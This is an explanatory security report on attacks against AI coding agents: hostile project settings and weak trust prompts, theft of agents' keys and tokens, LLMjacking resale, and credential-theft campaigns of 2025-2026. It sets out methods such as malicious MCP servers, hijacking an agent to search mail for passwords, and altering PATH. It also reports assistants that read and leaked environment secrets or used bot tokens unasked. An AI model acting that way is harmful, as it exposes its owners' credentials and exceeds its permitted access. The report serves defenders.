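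A real attacker's gain would depend on what the team has stored on the computer. One with a copy of public code and no passwords is hardly worth attacking, but one with the keys for publishing the team's software would let the attacker publish in the team's name. Utevsky advises teams to run the agent only on changes that someone has already reviewed, and to keep production keys off the machine. Both measures make the agent somewhat less convenient, since teams often use an automatic check so that a person doesn't have to look first.

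A project's settings may also widen an agent's permissions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Mindgard found that project settings can affect how tightly the software confines the agent and when the agent asks for approval. In Claude Code, project settings can approve particular tool calls in advance. Owners who have chosen cautious settings should therefore check which file takes priority when a project's settings conflict with their own.

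### Who is responsible after the user clicks to trust

When hostile settings run after a developer has clicked "Yes, I trust this folder", the developer and the maker of the agent can each blame the other. Utevsky reports that Anthropic treats the click as consent to everything in the project's configuration. On this view, the MCP flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu described was a real flaw because code ran before the user had answered, but the system is working as designed if code runs after the user agrees. Anthropic declined the Adversa report on those grounds.

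This position has some merit. Developers already run programs from the projects they download, and a hostile installation script could do as much damage as a hostile hook. Someone who trusts the rest of a project has no special reason to distrust its agent settings. Datadog Security Labs similarly advises treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script.

The question on the screen may not tell the user any of this. Claude Code used to warn that project settings could run code, and offered to open the project with its MCP servers off. In version 2.1, Anthropic replaced that warning with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. Utevsky compared four coding agents in 2026 and found that each started the project's MCP servers once the user accepted. Acceptance was the default, so pressing Enter once started the servers.

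| Agent | Mentions MCP servers | Lists them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | No | No |

Claude Code also warns more strongly about a lesser danger. If a project tries to turn off the approval step for the agent's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a red warning and makes refusal the default. It shows no such warning for an MCP server, although the server can be any program the attacker likes and runs with the user's full rights. Anthropic says that the two settings concern different parts of the system and that the red warning is an extra layer of defence. That explains how the difference arose, but users still can't meaningfully consent to something they aren't told about.

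The makers' case is weaker still when the settings change after the user has approved a project. In February 2026 Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that their coding agents would run new commands in a previously approved project without asking the user again. All three closed the reports without treating the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic expects users to rely on code review to catch bad changes. OpenAI objected that users would tire of repeated prompts.

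OpenAI is right about repeated prompts in general, but project settings seldom change once a team has set them up. Mindgard expects most users to see no prompts in an ordinary week. It also points out that a contractor who joins in July inherits the trust a colleague gave in January. The colleague agreed to open a particular set of files and could not judge the contractor's later work.

Other makers have accepted more responsibility. Cursor fixed its version of the problem in 13 days, and VS Code prompts the user again when an MCP server's configuration changes. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let a project's settings run commands through Amazon Q. The user had to trust the project first, but AWS classed the flaw as a failure to enforce a trust boundary. SC Media reports that the security company Wiz reported the flaw to AWS on 20 April and that a patch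 followed on 12 May.

GitHub's response to the Rules File Backdoor falls between the two. Like Cursor, it replied that users were responsible for reviewing what the assistant produced, but less than two months later it added its warning about hidden text. A maker can evidently improve a product without first settling who was to blame. It seems fair to hold users responsible for opening a stranger's project, as long as the maker shows them what will run and asks again when that changes.

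### What each defence leaves open

A better approval prompt would refuse by default, show each command in full and reappear when something changes. Mindgard proposes that the agent store a hash of each settings file, a short fingerprint of its contents, and check it at the start of every session. If the hash no longer matched, the agent would show what changed and who changed it. Codex already does something similar for hooks, skipping any whose exact definition the user hasn't reviewed. But Datadog Security Labs notes that the review doesn't cover the script the definition points to, so an attacker can change the script without triggering another review. In Datadog's tests, Codex also started a project's MCP servers without a second review. Approval prompts also don't help in automatic runs, because nobody is there to read them.

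Signing lets the recipient of an add-on check who published it and whether anyone has altered it since. This stops a stranger from passing off a doctored copy as genuine. It would not have protected users of Amazon Q in July 2025, because the hostile code came through Amazon's own release process and would have carried any signature Amazon applied.

Pinning a version means naming the exact release to install, so that new ones aren't installed automatically. Someone who had pinned an earlier release of Amazon Q would have avoided the hostile code, but anyone who had pinned 1.84.0 would have kept that code until they heard about the problem. Pinning also delays good updates, such as Cursor's fix. And it controls only the code on the owner's machine. If an add-on passes its requests to an online service, the publisher can change what that service does at any time.

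Administrators can lock some settings so that neither a project nor the user can change them. In Claude Code, a settings file managed by an administrator overrides all other settings, including those in a downloaded project. Utevsky recommends using it to stop projects from approving their own MCP servers and to fix the list of actions that need no approval. Adversa's Polyakov, quoted in Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, has seldom seen anyone use this option. The administrator also has to think of every setting that matters. Datadog Security Labs got Claude Code to run a counterfeit copy of Git, the program that tracks changes to code, by altering the list of folders where the computer looks for programs. Utevsky's recommended lock doesn't cover that list.

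Anthropic has so far dealt with dangerous project settings one at a time. Utevsky counts three such patches in six months and would prefer a general rule that a project's own files can't change any setting that lets more code run. That rule would close more gaps than another patch, but each developer who joins a team would have some extra setup to do.

Until then, the safest way to open an unfamiliar project is on a disposable computer or virtual machine with no passwords or keys on it, as Datadog Security Labs advises. A hostile setting may still run there, but there will be little for it to steal. The kitchen shop doesn't need to open strangers' projects, so it can concentrate on its control panel and add-ons. It can also ask the payment company to cap each day's refunds, because someone who changes the agent's settings can't raise a limit that is kept outside them.

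## How credential harvesters steal and use logins and keys

An agent's settings often contain working keys, which a credential harvester can copy without changing the settings. The harvester can then use the keys from another computer, where the agent's rules don't apply. Other credentials are in browsers and old emails, or on public websites where their owners posted them by mistake.

### What each credential opens

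Someone who runs an agent has three kinds of credential worth stealing. A login gives access to the person's account with an AI service, including past conversations and any connected mailbox or files. An API key lets a thief use models and bill the usage to its owner. The third kind is the tokens the agent holds for other services, such as the OAuth token that lets the kitchen shop's agent read the support mailbox.

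| Stolen credential | What the thief gets | How long it works | Does a new password stop it? | Does a second login factor stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password to an AI account | Conversations and connected services | Until the owner changes it | Yes, for new logins | Usually |
| Session cookie for an AI account | The same | Until it expires or the provider ends the session | Only if the provider also ends open sessions | No |
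| API key | Model use at the owner's expense | Until it expires or the owner cancels it | No | No |
| Token for another service | Whatever the token covers, such as mail or customer records | From minutes to years | Depends on the service | No |

A second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, protects only the login. The website then gives the browser a session cookie, and a thief who copies that cookie can skip the login. Software sends API keys and tokens with no person present to type a code, so a second factor doesn't protect them either.

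Tokens vary most in how long they last. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a study by the login software vendor Okta, found that most of the stolen tokens in one common format expired within an hour, though others in that format can last for years. A short lifespan may not help much, because many programs also hold a longer-lasting refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. A thief who steals the refresh token can often do the same.

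### From an infected computer to a buyer

Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session cookies and files. Okta examined a batch of data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which appeared free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. One user in Israel had downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV* containing an infostealer called Remus, which took OpenAI session data from Chrome.

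Dealers sell the data from each computer as a "log", a folder of logins, cookies and keys. They charge weekly or monthly subscriptions and give some logs away to attract customers. Buyers use software that searches thousands of logs for sessions with particular AI services, and some sellers include a program that checks whether a session still works. Buyers then load the session into an "anti-detect" browser, built to get past security checks, and connect through a proxy so that the visit seems to come from a plausible location.

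Okta found 561 different Anthropic session tokens on 404 of the infected computers (about 7%), and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. Okta's conclusion that most of the infected computers held AI-related tokens is true only if the count includes Google's general login tokens, which open every Google service and don't show that the owner used AI.

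An unexpired token may still fail because the provider has ended the session or the owner's company accepts connections only from its own network. Okta counted tokens by expiry date and not by successful logins, so its figure may include tokens that would fail. IBM's *Cyberthreats in 2026* (2026) reports that more than 300,000 ChatGPT credentials were for sale in 2025, and some of those may not have worked either.

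API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24 that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Most people who download a doctored game probably have no API key to steal, whereas a developer's laptop may have several.

### Keys in the agent's settings

MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* describes technique AML.T0083, in which a thief reads an agent's configuration to get the credentials for its tools. The thief doesn't need to run the agent or deceive the model.

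Coding agents make the search easy because they keep their settings in standard places. According to Anthropic, one Claude Code file in the user's home folder holds the login session and the user's MCP server configurations, which may include keys for other services. Claude Code also keeps the five most recent backups of its configuration files, so a key deleted from the current file may remain in a backup.

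Okta reports that newer versions of infostealers look in the known locations of AI tools' settings and search for text in the format of an Anthropic or OpenAI key. One infected laptop at the kitchen shop could give a thief an employee's AI session, the key the support agent's usage is billed to, and the tokens for the mailbox and customer database.

### Searching for secrets through the agent

A thief who controls an agent can also use it to find credentials that aren't in its settings. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* (technique AML.T0098) lists places where a thief might find them, including shared documents, code repositories, email, Slack messages and personal notes.

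Suppose the shop's manager emailed a new employee the password for the payment company's website. The support agent has no login there, but it can search the mailbox. A thief who takes over the agent asks it to find onboarding messages, and it returns the password. The thief can then log in to the payment company, where the agent's $200 refund limit doesn't apply. An agent that can only read mail may therefore give a thief access to systems its owner never connected to it.

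A model is well suited to this search because it can also recognise "same as the alarm code, plus the year" as a clue to a password, while conventional scanners look for the fixed formats of known keys. The search may also look like ordinary work in the log, since the agent reads email every day. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* describes a real attack in which malware used a coding agent already installed on the victim's computer to search for secrets.

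### Leaks that need no thief

An agent can expose a secret while doing a legitimate task. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. Environment variables are values that the operating system makes available to programs, and developers often store keys in them. The assistant reported that it had leaked production passwords and HR tokens after repeatedly reading whole configuration files across ten sessions.

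The assistant's admission is weak evidence, like Grok's remark about a rogue employee, and a log of the commands the assistant ran would be better. But this kind of exposure can happen in ordinary use. If the model runs on a provider's servers, any password the agent reads is sent there, and a copy may also remain in the saved transcript. The password is then outside the place where its owner meant to keep it, even if no criminal ever sees it.

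In *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that an agent read a file of secrets, displayed the tokens for several Telegram bots and then tried to send messages with them, all without being asked. The account is unconfirmed. Endor Labs' *Secrets in AI generated code* reports that AI assistants also copy live keys into the code they write. Endor Labs thinks they do this because the code they were trained on contained keys too.

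Claude Code has leaked secrets by saving commands that users approved. When it prompts for permission to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", and Claude Code may then save the exact command, including any database password in it, in the project's local settings file. If that file later reaches a public repository, anyone can read the password.

The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 public copies and that 1,122 of them (1.1%) contained at least one secret. The secrets included 379 database passwords and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets worked, but one company it warned confirmed that its key had been active.

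The risk grows as users approve more commands. Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes but in fewer than one in 500 under 500 bytes, according to KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026). Counting older versions of files and agents' transcripts, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

The security company Lakera had earlier searched npm packages for the same file. According to the bdtechtalks article *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)*, 428 of roughly 46,500 packages contained it, and 33 of those files, or one in 13, held live credentials. That share is much higher than Apiiro found on GitHub, but the two companies searched different places and may have counted secrets differently, so the figures give only a rough range.

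Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, replied that the file is meant to stay on the user's computer. In a comment reproduced in Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), he argued that Claude Code automatically tells Git to ignore the file, so people must have created and added these copies by hand. But KIberblick points out that the setting applies only to one computer, so a colleague who copies the project to another machine doesn't get it. It also has no effect on a file already in the repository. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a change listing Claude as a co-author had altered the file, which suggests that Claude itself often contributed to the leak.

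Cherny also recommended scanning for secrets and said that Anthropic would try building a basic scanner into Claude Code. Scanning would help, but two common scanners both missed 215 of Apiiro's 1,122 files. These scanners look mainly for long random strings in known key formats, so they can miss a password that someone made up, which can look like an ordinary word.

Harvesters can run the same searches. A researcher at ironPeak who had accidentally published one of these files wrote a free program that finds others in about three minutes. The program lets security teams check their own projects, but thieves can use it just as easily. By early November, half of the affected repositories had exposed their secrets for at least 217 days. Deleting the file doesn't end the exposure, because Git keeps old versions and other people may have copied the project.

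### Reselling model access

Thieves can use a stolen API key to sell access to AI models at the key owner's expense. In May 2024, the cloud security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking in a report on an early case (Brucato, 2024). A thief broke into a computer running an outdated web framework, copied its cloud credentials and tried to use Claude through the victim's cloud account.

The thief's software could test credentials for ten AI services. It sent a deliberately faulty request, and the error showed whether the account could use the model. It also checked whether the account's owner was recording prompts. Brucato found signs of a reverse proxy, a server that takes requests from paying customers and passes them on using stolen accounts. The customers never see the keys, so they can't copy or resell them.

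Brucato calculated what such a theft could cost at the prices of the time. Claude 2 cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens, and an account could process 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080 a day

This is the most a thief could have spent under those limits, not an actual bill. Suppose the kitchen shop has a key limited to 100,000 tokens a minute in one region, at the same 2024 price of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. A thief who uses the key constantly costs the shop 100 × $0.016 × 60 × 24, or $2,304 a day. If someone steals the key at 9 p.m. on Friday and the shop cancels it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the bill is $5,760. A spending cap of $50 a day would have limited the bill to $200 over those four calendar days. The bill for a newer model would change in proportion to its price per token.

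Real bills can be much larger. In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) reports that a software architect was billed $25,000 for unauthorised use, and an organisation nearly $1 million. Okta also mentions an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key.

Kirk found access on sale at discounts of 70% to 90%. At 80% off, a reseller would earn about $460 from the use that cost the kitchen shop $2,304, and can profit at that price because somebody else pays for the model. Low prices don't always come from theft, since some sellers rely on free credits. One service, Poison Claude, had nearly 900 active users and relied on the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business gives to customers. Other sellers open fake accounts to collect credits meant for start-ups. The provider bears the loss in these schemes, but when a key is stolen, its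 owner is charged for the use. The owner may also come under suspicion if a buyer uses the model to commit another crime, because the activity can be traced to the owner's account.

Microsoft calls the best-documented resale group Storm-2139. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that people were generating illicit content with its customers' keys. It sued ten unidentified people that December. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

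Microsoft alleges that the group collected exposed customer credentials from public sources. Some members wrote the tools, while others adapted them and sold access, often with several levels of service. Users then made images that included sexual images of celebrities without their consent, so the harm went beyond the customers' bills. Microsoft also alleges that one defendant's proxy used what appear to be stolen Google keys, which would mean the group did not rely on a single provider. These are claims in a civil lawsuit, although the court did allow Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation.

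Resellers now look for unprotected AI servers as well as keys. Sysdig describes sellers who scan for these servers automatically, test what the servers can do and resell access. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy systems in December 2025 and January 2026. Because the targets were decoys, the figure shows strong interest but not how many real owners lost money.

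### Which defence protects which credential

| Defence | Login to an AI account | Key for model use | Tokens for other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device-bound session | Stops a copied session, where the website supports it | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens | Shorten the use of a stolen session | Can replace a permanent key, where the provider allows it | Limit both time and access |
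| Secret store | Little effect on browser sessions | Keeps the key out of settings files | Keeps tokens out of settings files |
| Spending cap | Limits the bill if the account has one | Limits the bill | No effect |
| Quick revocation | End every open session | Cancel the key and issue another | Disconnect the agent at the other service |

A device-bound session ties the login to one computer with a cryptographic key, so a cookie copied to another computer doesn't work. Chrome 145 for Windows supports this through Google's Device-Bound Session Credentials, but each website has to add support too. Google had earlier tried encrypting sensitive browser data, but infostealer developers quickly found ways around it. Binding the session is a stronger defence because it still works after a thief has copied the data, but it doesn't stop malware from acting on the victim's own computer.

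For connections to other services, Okta recommends OAuth with short-lived access tokens and a refresh token kept in the operating system's keychain or a password manager. It also recommends Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, which lets only the original application use the token. Narrow permissions matter just as much, because if the kitchen shop's token opens only the support mailbox, a thief can't use it to read the owner's mail, however long the token lasts.

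KIberblick suggests that developers refer to environment variables filled from a secret store, so that a saved command contains the variable's name instead of the password. Okta, however, advises against plain-text keys in environment variables. KIberblick's method would have prevented the leaks through Claude Code's approval file, but the assistant in Udinmwen's report read the variables themselves. It is safer for the software around the model to fetch the key and add it to each request, so that the model never receives it. With any of these methods, the shop still has to find and change passwords left in old emails.

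Owners can also restrict an API key to listed network addresses. This suits the kitchen shop's support agent, which runs on one server, better than a developer who works from hotels. Caps and address lists work even before anyone notices the theft.

Apiiro advises replacing every credential exposed in a leak before cleaning up the files, because the old key works until someone cancels it. After an infostealer infection, the owner should replace the credentials from a different computer, or the malware may copy the new ones too.

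## Credential theft since 2025

Since 2025, security companies have published very large counts of stolen credentials. Few of these counts measure theft from AI agents, and the companies often don't know what the thieves did next. Some thieves want AI accounts and keys, others use AI to steal ordinary passwords, and a few do both.

### IBM's 300,000 ChatGPT credentials

IBM's X-Force security researchers counted more than 300,000 stolen ChatGPT credentials in 2025, according to Hurley's *Infostealers nab 300,000 ChatGPT credentials*. They searched the dark web for logins to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini, Perplexity and Claude. They couldn't identify many of the logins, because people often sign in through an account with another company, such as Google or Apple, and have no separate password for the AI service. The count therefore can't show whether ChatGPT accounts are at more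 risk than Claude or Gemini accounts.

IBM describes the credentials differently on two pages. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) has a heading about credentials "observed for sale on the dark web". On the same page, IBM adds that they matched infections and leaked collections from 2024 and earlier, and that none of those posted were still valid. In a press release, IBM (2026) omits both points and writes that infostealers "led to the exposure of" the credentials in 2025, which sounds as if the malware stole them that year.

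It isn't clear which credentials IBM means by "posted". It may mean only the samples of stolen logins that someone put on forums in February 2025 while claiming to have taken more than 20 million accounts. In that case, nobody has said how many of the other logins worked. If IBM means all 300,000, none of them could be used to log in to ChatGPT, but a buyer could still try the old passwords on other sites, since many people reuse them.

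IBM doesn't say how many different people the credentials belonged to. Dealers copy and repackage old data, so one person's login can appear in several collections. IBM also doesn't say how many of the accounts thieves entered. It warns in the press release that an attacker with a working login to a chatbot account could steal data or insert malicious prompts.

The connection to agents is weaker still, because many account owners have only asked ChatGPT questions and never connected a mailbox or files. Reading their past conversations could still be a serious breach, particularly if they had pasted in company documents, but the thief could not act on their behalf.

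Hurley cites a reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so 300,000 credentials amount to about one for every 2,700 users, or 0.04%. This comparison is rough because duplicates inflate the figure, while people who sign in through Google or Apple are missing from it. The 20 million accounts claimed by the forum seller would amount to one for every 40 users, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

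The figure doesn't show growth either. Ryan Anschutz, who leads X-Force's incident response in North America, told Hurley that the volume was "consistent with the prior year". If ChatGPT gained users during that time, the number of exposed logins per user fell. IBM concludes that AI services now carry the same credential risk as other important business software, but neither its index page nor its press release gives a figure for that software.

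Most of these thefts were probably incidental, since infostealers take whatever passwords a browser has saved. Anschutz saw no sign in early 2026 that infostealers were singling out AI desktop applications. Nick Hyatt of the security company GuidePoint hadn't seen them target language models either, but thought they eventually would. Okta has since reported that newer infostealers search for AI tools' settings and keys.

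### The Salesloft Drift theft

The evidence of harm is much firmer for the Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025. Drift is a chat agent that businesses use to talk to potential customers. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, so Drift's owner, Salesloft, had access to tokens for many organisations.

The thief started with one token stolen from Salesloft. Tyler McLellan, a Google threat analyst quoted in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, said the token gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Google's advisory that month did not explain how the thief got the first token. Salesloft brought in Coalition and Google's Mandiant to investigate.

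*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the Salesforce exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thief first counted each type of record, such as accounts, users and support cases, to find out what each organisation had. The thief then ran queries to retrieve the records, including one for up to 10,000 cases. An automated program did this for one organisation after another.

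After copying the data to their own servers, the thief searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look because customers and staff sometimes paste passwords into them while trying to fix a problem. Larsen and colleagues think the main purpose of the theft was to find credentials. The thief also deleted the query jobs, but Salesforce's logs were unaffected, so victims could still reconstruct what had happened.

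On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, including the refresh tokens that could have produced new ones. Google said the attacks stopped then. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store.

Customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were also at risk, contrary to what Salesloft had indicated. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google told all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the platform as potentially stolen. A company that had relied on Salesloft's earlier statement would have left its other tokens in place for another week.

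Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Both statements could be true, because Google's figure includes organisations that may have lost nothing, and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers. Neither figure shows how many organisations had live passwords in the stolen data.

Investigators also differed on how the thief chose victims. McLellan called the theft opportunistic, affecting any organisation that had connected Drift to Salesforce. Cory Michal, head of security at AppOmni, told The Hacker News that the thief had targeted particular organisations, many of them security and technology companies, and may have been preparing to attack their customers. McLellan's explanation seems more likely, because many users of a sales chat agent would be technology companies anyway.

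The data theft is well established, but as of CyberScoop's report in late August, Mandiant had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials in its current investigations. That was only about a week after the tokens stopped working, so it is weak evidence that nobody used the credentials later.

### Was Drift an attack on an agent?

Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens because they were genuine, and it would have accepted a calendar program's tokens in the same way. The thief didn't have to deceive the chat agent with a message or a planted instruction, and no model made a bad decision. Michal described stolen tokens and connections between cloud services as a long-known blind spot, so the weakness is older than AI agents. A prompt-injection filter would have made no difference, though a company that classified the case as an AI attack might buy one.

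However, the thief took the access that businesses had given an agent to do its job. A sales team's agent must reach customer records to be of much use, so companies that adopt agents will create many more such access tokens and leave them with suppliers. The case matters to defenders even though the model behaved properly, because it is one of the few confirmed losses through an agent's connections.

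Drift reasonably counts as a theft of an agent's credentials, but it does not belong in estimates of how often attackers succeed in manipulating a model.

The distinction affects what a customer can do. If the kitchen shop rented its chat agent from a supplier, its rule about checking returns would not stop a thief who had the supplier's tokens. The shop could narrow the token's permissions, remove old passwords and watch the account the agent uses in the customer database. Larsen and colleagues advise Drift customers to check that account's logs, where a sales agent's sudden requests for thousands of support cases should stand out.

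### Scanners disguised as AI crawlers

In the summer of 2026, thieves disguised their programs with the names of AI companies. A program that visits a website identifies itself with a line of text called a user agent. AI companies publish the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for them, so that site owners can let them in, but any other program can give the same name.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* describes scanners that posed as 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. The scanners requested private keys, password stores and .env files, which store applications' database passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. Some website owners expose these files by mistake.

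Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 internet addresses, in almost identical volumes. Markovic (2026) reports in *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* that none of those addresses was in the ranges published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity or Amazon. The scanners never requested robots.txt, the file in which a site sets out its rules for crawlers. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file and requested no credential files.

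This is good evidence that the crawlers were fake, but GreyNoise could not confirm that any website had returned a file. The 824 addresses are the sources of the requests, so they don't indicate how many thieves or victims there were. The requests also don't show that the scanners used AI, because an ordinary program can request a list of files under a false name.

Decoy credentials give a better idea of what such thieves want. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of decoy servers that offered visitors fake cloud credentials. Any attempt to use them triggered an alert. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of credentials. Within ten seconds, it was trying them on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and requesting the cheapest of Amazon's own models. Amazon refused all 19 requests because the decoy accounts had no permissions.

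Machines in other places repeated the pattern over the next few days, and the thieves took more than 50 sets of credentials in all. The files they looked for included the settings of Claude, Cursor and the coding assistant Aider, and files for OpenAI and Anthropic keys. They were therefore looking for AI access in particular, including keys that belong to agents.

hrbrmstr couldn't tell whether one person or several ran the machines, or why they chose the cheapest model. They may have been checking that keys worked before selling them, or looking for free computing. Not every thief had the same interest. A separate operator tried decoy keys on Amazon's email and text message services, which would suit a spammer.

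Replacing leaked keys overnight is too slow, because a thief who tests a key within ten seconds can use it for hours before it is replaced. Decoy keys can provide an early warning, since a quick test triggers an alert while the thief is still at work. To detect scanners disguised as an AI company's crawler, site owners can check the crawler's address against the company's published list. In October, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* on a scanner that used 32 names, so a list of suspicious names would soon be out of date.

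### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

The attacker clearly used AI as a tool in a campaign that Google made public on 8 September 2026. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned other targets and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mandiant, which investigated the case, suspects that the attacker wanted money.

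The agents fixed technical problems and changed internet addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the first victim's systems, so it looked legitimate. This would have helped the attacker, because the victim supplied the computing power and the other targets would have directed any suspicion at the victim.

The case gives companies a reason to respond faster, but it isn't evidence that the attacker deceived a victim's agent. The published accounts don't report how many of the stolen credentials were for AI services or what the attacker did with them. The theft still matters to anyone defending an agent, because a password stolen by an AI opens the same accounts as one stolen by a person.

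Google said in September that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack. In the six-hour campaign, a person had prepared the instructions. The title of Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), published on 16 November, suggests that the September statement may already be out of date.

In the same September report, Google described attackers who steal access to AI by taking API credentials and running their own AI workloads in victims' clouds. One group, which Google suspects has links to China, apparently installed open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in hacked cloud systems. This kept its prompts away from AI companies that might have noticed the misuse. The owner of the cloud account may have to pay for the computing even if no AI key was stolen.

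The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) also covers TeamPCP, a criminal group that hides credential-stealing malware in software packages. The group sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion groups. Its newer malware, DUSTMAKER, also plants files in the folders that coding assistants use. Riley reports that the group has published doctored copies of MCP servers too.

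An agent's own login was the target in a smaller case from 2026. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes a package for Codex users that secretly sent their login tokens to an outside address for a month. The code that did this was only in the npm version. The package's author said nobody had shared the data with third parties, but did not explain why the tool needed the tokens. The Next Web counts roughly 29,000 weekly npm downloads and more than 60,000 mobile installations as exposed, but neither figure measures how many people lost tokens. One developer may download a package many times, and some users may never have logged in to Codex.

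### 50,000 credentials from 19,000 servers

The largest campaign of the year to involve agents' credentials ran from 9 to 19 November. CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, published on 30 November, reports the theft of more than 50,000 credentials in total. The thief exploited React2Shell, a year-old flaw in software for building websites, which let anyone run code on an unpatched server without logging in.

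IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) describes how the thief found targets. Whenever a website gets a new security certificate, the certificate appears in a public log. The thief's software checked six of these logs every three minutes, tested new sites for the flaw and searched vulnerable servers for secrets. A new website could therefore come under attack within minutes. On some servers, the software also connected to the victim's databases and copied the victim's code.

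CloudSEK based its account on records from the attacker's systems, including a log of 1.9 million lines. These records are much better evidence than a seller's claim on a forum because they show what the attacker collected. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) notes that CloudSEK has not named the attacker.

*AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) describes the 19,000 "victims" reported in some accounts as hosts, meaning individual servers. CloudSEK linked the campaign to just over 400 organisations. That would average nearly 50 servers per organisation, which seems high for a group that included small businesses, so CloudSEK may not have been able to identify every server's owner.

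Many of the "logins" in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) were keys and tokens for software. The stolen items included cloud and database credentials, cryptocurrency keys, and API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Gemini. No breakdown has been published, so the share that belonged to AI services is unknown.

The misuse of some stolen AI credentials is confirmed. The thief tested stolen AI keys with about ten providers and took login tokens for Claude Code. According to CloudSEK, the thief used those tokens to run AI requests at the victims' expense. If a stolen Amazon account didn't yet have access to Anthropic's models, a script filled in the application form. The thief also used stolen cloud accounts to scan for more victims.

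But the thief didn't necessarily take control of the victims' agents. A Claude Code token lets someone use the model on the owner's subscription, and the accounts of the campaign mention only that use. The owner's files and tools are on the owner's computer, so the thief would need another way to reach them. In these cases the thief had already broken into a server, which was probably more serious than the token theft.

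AI's contribution to the theft is harder to judge. CloudSEK calls the campaign AI-powered, and Faisal attributes the checking and ranking of secrets to AI tools. But ordinary scripts can test a key or sort keys by value, and a thief's software was already testing credentials for ten AI services in 2024. AI may have made the software quicker to write or better at recognising unusual secrets, but the campaign would still have failed against patched servers.

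Cybersecurity Dive reports on research by Cisco's Talos group into another automated campaign, in which different thieves used React2Shell to steal AI tool keys and cloud passwords. A single software change would have protected a server against both campaigns.

Patching a server after the theft doesn't cancel the stolen keys, and the React2Keys thief also added their own login key to servers, which would let them back in. If the kitchen shop's website and agent shared an infected server, the shop would have to replace the agent's AI key, its mailbox token and the payment key, and remove the thief's login key. Running the agent on a separate server would have kept a flaw in the website from exposing those keys. Arghire (2026), in *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation*, describes the thief as stockpiling credentials, so an owner has good reason to replace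 stolen keys even if no strange bills have appeared.

### The cases compared

The table grades relevance by whether a case involved credentials that an agent holds or that open an agent's account.

| Case | Count | Counted by | Confirmed misuse | Relevance to agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT logins for sale, 2025 | More than 300,000 credentials, possibly with duplicates | IBM | None reported | Low: a login doesn't show that the owner had connected any tools |
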